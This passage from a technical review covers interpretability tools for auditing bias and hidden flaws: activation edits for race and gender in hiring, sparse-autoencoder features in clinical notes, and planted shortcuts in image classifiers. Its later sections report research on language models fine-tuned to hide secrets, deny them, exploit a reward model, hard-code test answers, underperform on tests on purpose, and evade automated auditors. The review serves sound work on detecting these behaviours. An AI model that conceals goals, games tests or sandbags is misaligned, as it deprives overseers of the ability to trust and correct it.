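3. Find the neutral midpoint. The position of z along u, written ⟨z, u⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The midpoint is b = ½(⟨m₁, u⟩ + ⟨m₂, u⟩).
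4. As the model reads a résumé, replace every z with z′ = z − (⟨z, u⟩ − b)u.

After the edit for a single attribute, every activation has the same position along u, halfway between the two groups. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender together, at every layer and every token.

Suppose z has only two entries, with a White mean of (10, 3), a Black mean of (6, 1) and standard deviations of 2 and 1. The difference between the means is (4, 2), and dividing by the standard deviations gives (2, 2), so u's two components are equal. The edit therefore shifts both entries of z by the same amount so that they sum to 10, the midpoint between the groups' sums of 13 and 7. The White mean becomes (8.5, 1.5) and the Black mean (7.5, 2.5).

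The two group means still differ after the edit, so a probe could still tell the groups apart. The edit would remove the whole difference only if all the relevant entries varied equally, whereas the residualisation that Kim and colleagues applied to X-ray models did remove it all. Karvonen and Marks judged the edit by its effect on decisions rather than by whether a probe could tell the groups apart.

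A simpler method, called ablation, sets the position along u to zero instead of the midpoint. In the example, both groups lie well above zero, so ablation would push every input outside the range that the later layers normally receive. In early trials, ablation worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### What the edit changed besides the gap

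The remaining gaps, averaged over the four instructions, were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. Individual instructions left larger gaps. With one of them, Gemma-3 12B still selected women for interviews 5.4 points more often than men, but this amounts to only 12 of 222 decisions and could be partly noise.

Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to measure how much general ability the models lost. The table gives interview rates under the Meta prompt, averaged over the four instructions, and the change in MMLU score.

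| Model | White candidates, before and after | Black candidates, before and after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% → 33% | 46% → 33% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79% → 80% | 81% → 79% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81% → 86% | 85% → 87% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48% → 67% | 59% → 67% | −3.7 |

The gap closed in different ways. In Mistral, the acceptance rate for Black candidates fell to that of White candidates. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose well above the higher of the two original rates. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in overall acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. That can't be the full explanation for Gemma-3 12B, because removing a preference for one group should bring the two rates together somewhere between their old values. The edit probably disturbed other parts of the model's judgement, since it also moves the activations for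 words unrelated to race or gender. An employer who checked only the gap would miss that the model had become much less selective.

Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymised résumés, signalling race through membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, indicated a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory a White one. Graduates of the Black colleges had an advantage of up to 7.6 points, so deleting names from résumés would not have solved the problem. In the most impressive result, the same edit, with directions computed from the unrelated scenarios, brought these gaps below 2.5 points as well. Karvonen and Marks note that an earlier attempt to edit race inside language models had only about halved the bias and transferred poorly to new prompts.

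The study acknowledges that a college can also signal prestige or region, and treats the success of the race edit as its best evidence that the models were responding to race. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because an edit that can raise Gemma-3 12B's interview rate by 19 points for White candidates may also affect how the model weighs a college's reputation. Edits along unrelated directions would show how much of the improvement is specific to race, but the study reports none.

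### Predicting bias from a model's internals

The investigators knew about the hiring gaps before they examined the models' internals. In an appendix, Karvonen and Marks reversed the order, asking whether a model that seems fair under a simple prompt already shows internal signs of the bias that appears under a realistic one. They used attribution patching, which quickly estimates how much altering each internal feature would shift the balance between "yes" and "no". The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many.

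Models with more race- or gender-related features among their most influential features tended to show larger gaps later. When the models wrote out their reasoning, these features were easier to find by searching from a layer about 70% of the way through the model than from the final answer. This would fit a model that processes demographic information internally but doesn't mention it in its text. Karvonen and Marks drew no strong conclusion. They had few models and made many choices in the analysis, so the pattern might be due to chance, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

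Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, made a more systematic attempt. They represent a concept, such as "doctor", by the change in a sparse autoencoder's features when they push the model's activations towards that concept. If t, r₁ and r₂ are the resulting vectors for "doctor", "male" and "female", the bias score is

score = |cos(t, r₁) − cos(t, r₂)|

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high score means "doctor" lies closer to one gender than the other. Calculating the score requires no labelled test data, but the score does not seem to predict behaviour.

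Gao and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.85 with established measures of bias, but their full results are much less consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 1.00 with one behavioural measure and −0.94 with another. For Gemma 2 2B, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.94. These values are consistent with rankings of six items, and with so few items, high correlations in either direction can easily arise by chance. The score may suggest associations to test, but it can't replace testing the model's decisions.

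### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for racial associations in two versions of Gemma 2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. A sparse autoencoder computes a list of features f from the activations z, then tries to rebuild z from them:

ẑ = Wf + c

Each column of W is the direction that belongs to one feature, and c is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error and, in the classic version, adds a penalty on the size of the features:

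loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ|fⱼ|

The penalty forces most features to zero for any given token. Ahsan and Wallace used ready-made autoencoders with about 16,000 features, attached to each model's middle layer.

They ran the models on hospital discharge summaries of adults who had reported their race as Black or White. For each summary, they recorded each feature's highest value on any token. They then trained a classifier to predict race from these values, with a penalty that pushes it to rely on few features. In both models, the feature with the largest weight responded to the term "African-American".

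On its own, this feature predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. These scores are modest compared with those of the X-ray probes, though Ahsan and Wallace call the correlation strong. They point out that only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the task requires more than finding the word, but explicit mentions could still account for much of the score. If one patient in ten were Black and all the mentions were in their summaries, a plain text search for those mentions would reach an AUROC of about 0.7. Such a search would be an easy baseline to add.

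The feature responded most strongly to the words "Black" and "African-American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). It also responded strongly to mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with the police and cocaine. A similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had many of the same associations.

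Ahsan and Wallace first interpreted features using Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of automatically written labels, but many of the labels were misleading for medical text. A feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" fired on heart-valve replacements and tube changes in the hospital records. Another, labelled as relating to highway development, fired on "bypass" and other terms to do with blood flow. The labels come from general text, where these features respond most strongly to car parts and roads. An auditor searching the original labels for medical concepts would have missed both features. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new labels from the discharge summaries, using passages on which each feature fired and passages on which it didn't.

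### Turning the feature up

The responses to violence and prison suggested a hypothesis: the models might associate Black patients with violent behaviour. To test it, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models also had to state the patient's race and explain the answer. The investigators then steered the models by raising the feature for Black patients, number k in the list:

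f′ₖ = fₖ + α · f_max

f_max is the highest value of any feature on that input, and α sets the strength of the push. The researchers rebuilt the activations from the altered features and let the model continue.

When Ahsan and Wallace steered the models towards "Black", the share of patients labelled at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. The smaller model described every patient as Black, and the larger one described 78% as Black. Steering with features for white patients changed the share labelled at risk by only −1 and +9 points, although the models described 80% and 100% of the patients as white. None of the explanations given under steering towards "Black" mentioned race as a reason.

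Two choices by Ahsan and Wallace make the contrast between these numbers hard to interpret. First, they set the steering strength α on 100 other summaries, choosing the value that produced the most positive answers relative to how unnatural the text became. Because they tuned α to raise the same outcome they later measured, 0.51 and 0.80 are closer to a maximum than to a typical effect. Second, they took the white features from later layers, because the candidates in the middle layers fired on any use of the word "white", including in "white blood cell". A change in a later layer has fewer layers left in which to affect the answer. Still, the white features did change the stated race, so their small effect on predicted belligerence can't just be a failure of steering.

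### Invented patients and real notes

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by setting the feature to zero. They asked the models to invent short case descriptions of patients with a given condition and counted how many of 500 patients were Black. For comparison, they left the feature unchanged and told the models to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes.

| Condition | Original share of Black patients | With the instruction | With the feature removed |
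|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature had a larger effect than the instruction did in all three cases. The right share isn't obvious, because hypertension in pregnancy and fibroids are more common among Black women, but the original figures are clearly exaggerated.

The results were much weaker on tasks closer to clinical work. In one set, the model read a real patient's notes and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. In another, it decided whether to prescribe pain relief to patients who all needed it. Ahsan and Wallace inserted the patient's race into the text and compared the model's answers for otherwise identical Black and White patients. Calling a patient Black rather than White raised the odds of a "yes" by about 16% for cocaine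 abuse and 20% for gestational hypertension in the smaller model, and by about 67% for fibroids in the larger one (log-odds differences of 0.15, 0.18 and 0.51). On pain relief, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients.

This time they removed all the features that seemed to concern race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The gap didn't change in three of the five combinations of task and model. It fell by 0.05 for fibroids and by 0.03 for hypertension, about a tenth and about a sixth of the original gaps. Removing features in five layers at once was no more effective. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for White patients.

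Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race may be concentrated in a few features when the task is simple, but spread out and mixed with clinical concepts when the model processes a real case. An earlier paper from the same group, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), fits this explanation. It found that language models encode a patient's gender mainly in a narrow group of middle layers, while information about race is more dispersed. If race and clinical concepts do share features, removing all the racial information would also remove some medical information.

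The hiring study was much more successful, but its setup differed in almost every respect. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, edited every layer, and computed their directions from simple averages without a sparse autoencoder. Either team could find out which difference matters by running the other's method on its own task.

### What an intervention proves

Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering. Steering may move activations outside their normal range or work through a pathway that ordinary text rarely triggers. In the belligerence test, the model also generated text stating the patient's race before its answer, and that text may have caused part of the effect.

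The clinical tasks suggest this is a real concern. The models scored the same note differently for Black and White patients, and removing the race features left most of the difference in place. The features for Black patients could control the output on one task, but on other tasks the models seem to have used race mainly in ways that didn't depend on these features.

In the hiring study, the evidence that the models normally rely on race or gender comes from swapping names, which requires no inspection of their internals. The edit also shows that the gap depends on something it changes inside the model. For belligerence, the equivalent first step would be to write "African-American" or "white" into each summary and count the positive answers without steering. Ahsan and Wallace did this for the clinical tasks, but for belligerence they report only the steered results. They could also measure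 how strongly the feature activates on real notes about Black patients and keep the steering within that range.

Both studies would benefit from testing whether their effects are specific to race. Editing along a random direction is a weak control, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually carries little information, so changing it may do nothing. A harder test would compute a direction in the same way from groups that don't matter, such as candidates with even and odd application numbers, or from the real scenarios with the race labels shuffled. These edits would be scaled to move the activations as far as the race edit does. If they also closed the hiring gap or raised Gemma-3 12B's interview rate, the original result would be weaker evidence about race. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations only approximately, so the right baseline for steering is the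 rebuilt version with no feature raised.

Neither intervention shows that inspection would have found the bias unaided. Karvonen and Marks found the gaps by changing names, and they chose in advance to edit race and gender. Arcuschin and colleagues later found the same kinds of gap automatically, without access to activations. They also found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, preferred candidates who speak Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Their procedure caught 85% of the cases in which they had secretly instructed a model to be biased. An inspection tool therefore has to do better than a fairly effective method that needs only the model's answers.

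### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

The case for sparse autoencoders is weak when the investigator can already name the concept. Peng and colleagues describe 113 classification tasks on which sparse autoencoders failed to beat ordinary probes. They also describe a 2025 comparison by Wu and others, covering 500 concepts, in which ordinary probes detected concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did, as did asking a language model whether a text contained the concept. Prompting and further training were also better at getting a model to include a concept in its output.

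Some results that seem to favour sparse autoencoders depend on how researchers set up the comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, discusses classifiers that pool features over a whole text, as Ahsan and Wallace's did, while the competing probe uses only the last token. In one study it reviews, the apparent advantage shrank once the plain probe could also use the whole text. According to the survey, this doesn't explain every disagreement between studies, because they also differ in their models, layers and feature selection methods.

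Artificial data allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers know which features are present. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), plain probes detected the true features with an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. But the probes had labelled examples of each feature, which an auditor has only for concepts chosen in advance.

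A more basic worry is that the features may not be meaningful at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, even though they explained 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. An auditor using these tools could therefore miss a rare but harmful association.

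They then compared ordinary sparse autoencoders on real language models with versions in which they had fixed a component at random values or kept it close to them. The restricted versions did almost as well on the usual tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| How well automatic labels describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
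| Making targeted changes to the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that a sensible label and a successful edit are weak evidence that a feature corresponds to a concept the model itself uses. Sparse autoencoders may still learn something, because the restricted versions trained their other components, and in one of them the directions could turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues propose the restricted versions as a standard control. To apply it to the feature that links Black patients with cocaine and prison, researchers would train several restricted versions on the same layer, select the feature most predictive of race in each, and see whether the same associations appear.

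### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues prefer to use sparse autoencoders for discovery partly because mistakes do less harm there. If a detector relies on an unreliable feature, every miss is an error, but in a search the feature only has to give the investigator an idea. Once the investigator has put the idea into words, people or another model can label the data for that concept directly, without using the feature, and this will show if the idea is wrong. They cite a study that used the approach on human ratings of chatbot answers and found that raters often preferred toxic responses, a pattern few people would have thought to test for.

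Ahsan and Wallace's work partly fits this description. They chose race in advance but didn't start with a list of stereotypes. They read the passages on which the feature fired, noticed the mentions of police and gunshot wounds, and only then designed the question about belligerence. They would not have thought of that question from a probe's score for an entire note.

However, an investigator could also use a plain probe to score each token along a race direction, like the one Karvonen and Marks used, and read the highest-scoring passages. If "incarceration" and "cocaine" appeared there too, the sparse autoencoder would have added little to this finding. It would still have an advantage when the investigator doesn't know which attribute to look for.

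The main alternative to inspecting a model's internals for unknown biases may be asking a language model to guess them. Arcuschin and colleagues' procedure tests attributes that a language model proposes, so it is most likely to miss biases that nobody would think of. The procedure can also test suggestions from other sources. Researchers could give it a list of candidates from a sparse autoencoder and count the confirmed effects that were missing from the language model's own list.

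## Models trained with a known flaw as a test of inspection tools

An inspection tool is hard to grade on an ordinary model because nobody has a full list of that model's faults. Researchers therefore train a known flaw into a model, confirm that the model's output depends on the flaw, and check whether the tool reveals it. If they also train a second model without the flaw, they can count false alarms.

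### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues built classifiers with known flaws for three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they altered the training images of only one class, by pasting on a hospital tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays the altered class was "pre-puberty", so a network could learn to answer "pre-puberty" whenever it detected the tag.

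A network trained on such images might still ignore the signal. To check, the researchers took images without the signal that the network f did not assign to the altered class j, added the signal, and counted how many moved into that class:

spurious score = P( f(x + signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

If the network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and 180 of them switch to "pre-puberty" once they carry the tag, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Because they changed only the signal, a high score shows that the model uses it. They didn't study models with scores in between, although a model that relies on both a shortcut and real evidence is probably the more common problem in practice.

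The tests covered three kinds of tool. Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that most affect the output. Concept activation starts with example images of a concept the user has chosen, such as a tag. It finds the direction in the model's representation that distinguishes those images from others, then computes how strongly a class's score changes along that direction. Training-point ranking orders the training images by how much leaving each one out of training would change the model's error on a given test image.

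Three measures compare the explanations these tools produce:

- **Known signal.** How closely does the flawed model's explanation of a tagged image match the ideal one, which highlights only the tag? A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal.** How similar are the explanations of the flawed and normal models on images without the tag? A high value is bad, because a user who has only untagged images would notice nothing wrong.
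- **False alarm.** How similar are the explanations of the two models on tagged images? A high value is bad, because the normal model then appears to rely on the tag too.

For heatmaps, the researchers measured similarity with a standard index of how alike two images look. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays.

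| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown signal (low is good) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

An investigator who suspects that the model relies on the tag, and who looks at tagged images, will usually see the tag highlighted. The tools would give almost no help with the blur, even if the investigator guessed correctly that it matters.

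False alarms are the more serious problem. A variant of that measure compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal heatmap for a flawed one. On the dog task, the simplest method scored 0.76 for the normal model, which ignores the tag, and 0.71 for the flawed model, which depends on it. Its heatmaps gave slightly more reason to suspect the sound model than the flawed one. Guided backpropagation, which was best at highlighting a known tag, also had the highest false-alarm values on all three tasks. Earlier research had found that methods of this type produce maps that barely depend on a network's higher layers. That would explain both results, because such a map mostly shows what stands out in the image.

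The scores for an unknown signal are harder to interpret than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the heatmaps give no warning when the user doesn't know about the tag, but three of the four methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which on their scale means that the maps of flawed and normal models looked quite different. If two normal models trained from different random starts also scored about 0.37, that difference would not be evidence of the flaw. The researchers trained five models of each kind, so they could have compared normal models with each other, but they don't report this comparison.

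Concept activation gave fewer false alarms. It exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied examples of them, but it missed the blur even with examples. When they tested only concepts that a radiologist would think of, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores for flawed and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. They also tried a version that derives its own concepts from segments of the images. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

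Training-point ranking placed tagged training images at the top when the test image was also tagged, but someone first had to think of choosing a tagged test image. A common check on these rankings is the share of top-ranked images from the test image's class. That share was higher in flawed models, so a user who relied on it would have trusted the flawed models more.

### Two hundred people rate a dog classifier

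The researchers also asked 200 people to rate whether a dog classifier was ready for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told one group, but not the other, that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants received heatmaps, concept scores, ranked training images or only the model's predictions. The table gives median ratings.

| Tool | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, flawed model | Informed, normal model | Informed, flawed model |
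|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No tool led the uninformed participants to reject the flawed model. Among those who knew what to look for, only the concept scores did so, with a median of 2.

The tools had some effect on uninformed users. Those given heatmaps or concept scores gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, a point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. A 3 suggests some doubt, but it wouldn't stop anyone from deploying the model. People shown the ranked images gave both models a 3, so the images made them warier without helping them tell the two apart. Of the participants, 51 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Specialists who knew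 hand X-rays or dogs well might do better.

Studies like this one are still rare. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites a review of 381 papers on explanation methods, of which only 5% focused on evaluating the methods in any depth. He also describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best heatmaps for photographs of animals. Such a survey measures which explanations people like, but testing whether explanations help people find flaws requires planting a flaw in the model.

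### A signal that people can't see

The explanations might contain evidence of the flaw that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks on small artificial images of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell flawed from clean. The tool's score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. A score of 0.5 means the explanations contain nothing the classifier could use.

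The new score also corrects the earlier measures' lack of a common baseline. Cardozo and colleagues demonstrated this problem with two artificial heatmap tools, one giving ideal explanations and the other pure noise. The measure for an unknown signal barely distinguished them, giving the ideal tool 0.991 and the noise 0.996. On the new score, they received 0.82 and 0.51 respectively.

With real tools, every score was above 0.5. On one set of images, heatmaps scored between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the signal, and training-point ranking scored between 0.80 and 0.89. On the other set, heatmaps scored at least 0.987 for all three signals. The classifier was almost as accurate on heatmaps of images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it, even though a person would see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

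This is good evidence that a planted flaw changes a network's explanations even for unrelated images, but weaker evidence that anyone could use those changes to find an unknown flaw. The classifier learned from 140 networks that differed in precisely the flaw it had to detect, and an auditor who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for. A more relevant test would be to train the classifier on networks with a planted stripe and then apply it to networks with planted noise. If it still worked, it could warn of flaws that the auditor had not anticipated. The shapes are also far simpler than X-rays, and the heatmap scores differed considerably between the two sets of images.

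### Using a network's mistakes to find its shortcuts

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs only a held-out set of images with their correct classes. The user doesn't have to name the signal or label which images contain it. Their main example is Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a network can do well by recognising the background.

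With z = g(x) for the representation and h for the rest of the network, the method takes four steps for each class:

1. Cut the images that the network assigns to the class into patches and compute their activations. Then approximate these activations as sums of a few recurring patterns, here ten, using no negative numbers. Each pattern is a candidate concept, and the patches that contain most of it show a person what it might mean.
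2. Collect the network's mistakes: images of the class that it missed (false negatives) and images of other classes that it assigned to this one (false positives).
3. For each mistake, shift the activations in the direction that most reduces the error L, without changing any weights: z′ = z − d∇L, where d is the size of the step.
4. Record which concepts this correction switches on or off. A concept's bias score is the average of two net shares: how often the correction adds it to false negatives, and how often it removes it from false positives.

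Suppose the network mistakes a landbird in front of a lake for a waterbird. The image already contains a landbird's features, so the correction mostly has to add the missing land background. If corrections repeatedly add "vegetation" to misclassified landbirds, the network is probably using vegetation as a shortcut.

Vitry and colleagues treated concepts with a score above 0.55 as biased and removed them from the activations while the network ran. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%, so the improvement depended on choosing the right ones. An automatic labelling tool described the flagged patches with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds, which an auditor would easily recognise as backgrounds.

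The method was less successful on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the network had to recognise blond hair and could use gender as a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal gave 45.4% on average, with a spread of about 18 points between runs. No flagged concept correlated strongly with gender, and the automatic labels for a typical one were variations on "hair", which would be unlikely to alert an auditor to a problem in a hair-colour classifier. The patches suggested that the concept might concern the length or shape of the hair, which can stand in for gender, but a person has to make that judgement.

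The method also raises false alarms. In networks trained on coloured digits whose colour carried no information, it flagged 1.4 to 2.1 concepts per network on average. Vitry and colleagues say that the method doesn't invent biases, since these concepts did not correlate with colour and none scored above 0.7. But they set the threshold for flagging at 0.55, and an auditor who doesn't already know whether a network is biased would have to investigate each flagged concept. When the digits' colour did predict the label, removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy, in one version of the test from 31% to 15%. Colour and shape may have been so entangled in the representation that removing one damaged the other.

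Knowing the groups is still a large advantage. A method that retrains only the last layer, using images with labelled backgrounds, reached 92.9% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, though it used a larger network. The gradient method would be most useful as a first search for backgrounds or features worth labelling.

### Language models that keep secrets

Researchers can plant a flaw in a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Another followed an encoded instruction hidden in the prompt, such as one to answer in Polish. A third answered personal questions as if the user were a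 woman (or, in a second version, a man), but when asked the user's gender, it replied that it couldn't know.

The researchers had a smaller language model act as the auditor and guess the secret from different kinds of evidence. Two techniques for gathering evidence required no access to the audited models' internals. With prefilling, the researchers wrote the first words of the audited model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let it finish. With user sampling, they had it write the user's next message, on the theory that training had taught it to keep the secret only in its own answers.

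Other techniques used the model's activations. The logit lens takes the activations from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into words. This shows which words the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The researchers also gave the auditor the active features of a sparse autoencoder.

When the auditor asked about the secret directly, both techniques based on sampling text revealed the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The techniques based on activations also helped, but less. Almost no technique revealed the secret word, because training had suppressed that English word. Results improved when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

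As a control for the activation techniques, Cywiński and colleagues used ordinary questions to extract the same kind of evidence from the original model, before it had learned the secret. This evidence didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful evidence therefore came from what the models had learned in fine-tuning. The researchers also explain that activations revealed less under direct questioning because a model can refuse to answer without computing the secret, in which case its activations don't contain it.

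These auditors knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender they had only two options. An auditing game is closer to discovery, because the investigators know only that the model may have some hidden behaviour. Marks, Treutlein and others ran an early one in 2025 with a model trained to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that rated its answers. Three of four human teams found the objective, using tools that included sparse autoencoders. But people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

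### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version always flatters the user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

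The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, either using only examples of good concealment or, more strictly, by also penalising confessions. These combinations gave 56 models. The auditor could chat with a model and use one additional tool, then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

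With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had a second language model write many varied prompts and returned the target's responses:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many passages of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the first words already written | 51.6% |
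| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the second model's help, the same three sampling techniques were no better than chat, partly because the auditor rarely used them well. In two thirds of the runs where the auditor was able to make the model continue raw text, it never did so.

Tools that used the models' internals helped only in the easiest cases. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter concealment, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Steering the models towards honesty did harm because it often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these.

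Sparse autoencoders helped in one case. The auditor found a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat, but in 8 of 16 once it had a list of active features, several of which concerned the governance of AI. However, two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, and its active features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles instead. As with the heatmaps of simple shapes, the user had the evidence but couldn't turn it into the right hypothesis.

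Questioning therefore worked better than access to internals in both studies, but the comparison in *AuditBench* isn't entirely fair. The prompting tools tried many varied inputs, which the auditor could guide with hints, while the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens examined activations on 50 fixed, general prompts. If a behaviour appears only when the user claims to work for Anthropic, activations from other conversations may contain no trace of it. Applying the internal tools to the varied prompts would show how much of the gap comes from the inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 game by Taylor and others in which questioning alone failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

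The success rates also don't measure false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the auditor always had to submit ten guesses, so even a correct answer came with up to nine wrong ones. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are also obvious guesses for any chatbot. Running the auditor on the original Llama model and counting how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours would provide a baseline.

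A more recent approach retrains a small part of the model, on the idea that a model should quickly relearn a behaviour it already has. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested this on five models, each with a different hidden behaviour, by fine-tuning 5% of each model's parameters on open examples of each of the five behaviours. In four of the models, this brought out the hidden behaviour about as strongly as retraining all the parameters, but only when the examples matched that behaviour. The exception was laziness (completing only some of the items in a task), which none of the five models learned easily, including the one that already had it. Because the technique requires examples of the behaviour, it can only confirm behaviours the auditor already suspects.

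### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

All these tests rest on the assumption that a tool which finds a planted flaw would also find one that arose by accident. There is good reason to doubt this, because researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a model on one narrow topic. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and easily interpreted part of the model's representations, whereas a natural flaw may be spread more widely.

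Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft, for which they trained the secret-word and gender models only on data related to the secret. The models' activations were then biased towards the secret whatever the topic, which made the activation techniques unrealistically effective on the secret word. For the final version they added ten times as much unrelated conversation, and most of that advantage disappeared.

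In the broader comparison in *AuditBench*, the auditor found, averaged over all the tools, 51.3% of the behaviours in models trained on documents with the milder concealment, and 22.2% of the same behaviours in models trained on conversations with the stricter kind. How researchers plant a flaw can therefore matter more than which tool they test. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for four techniques that use a model's internals, and warns that benchmarks built from narrowly trained models seem to overstate how well such techniques work.

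*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a valid test model must show the planted behaviour reliably and should remain as capable as the model it came from. The paper also reviews what earlier studies checked, including whether the activations still look natural. According to the paper, the 2025 hidden-objectives game measured only how often the planted behaviour appeared.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The *AuditBench* models were specifically trained to avoid detection, unlike an X-ray classifier that relies on a hospital tag. A tool's low success rate on these models may underestimate how well it would find an ordinary bug.

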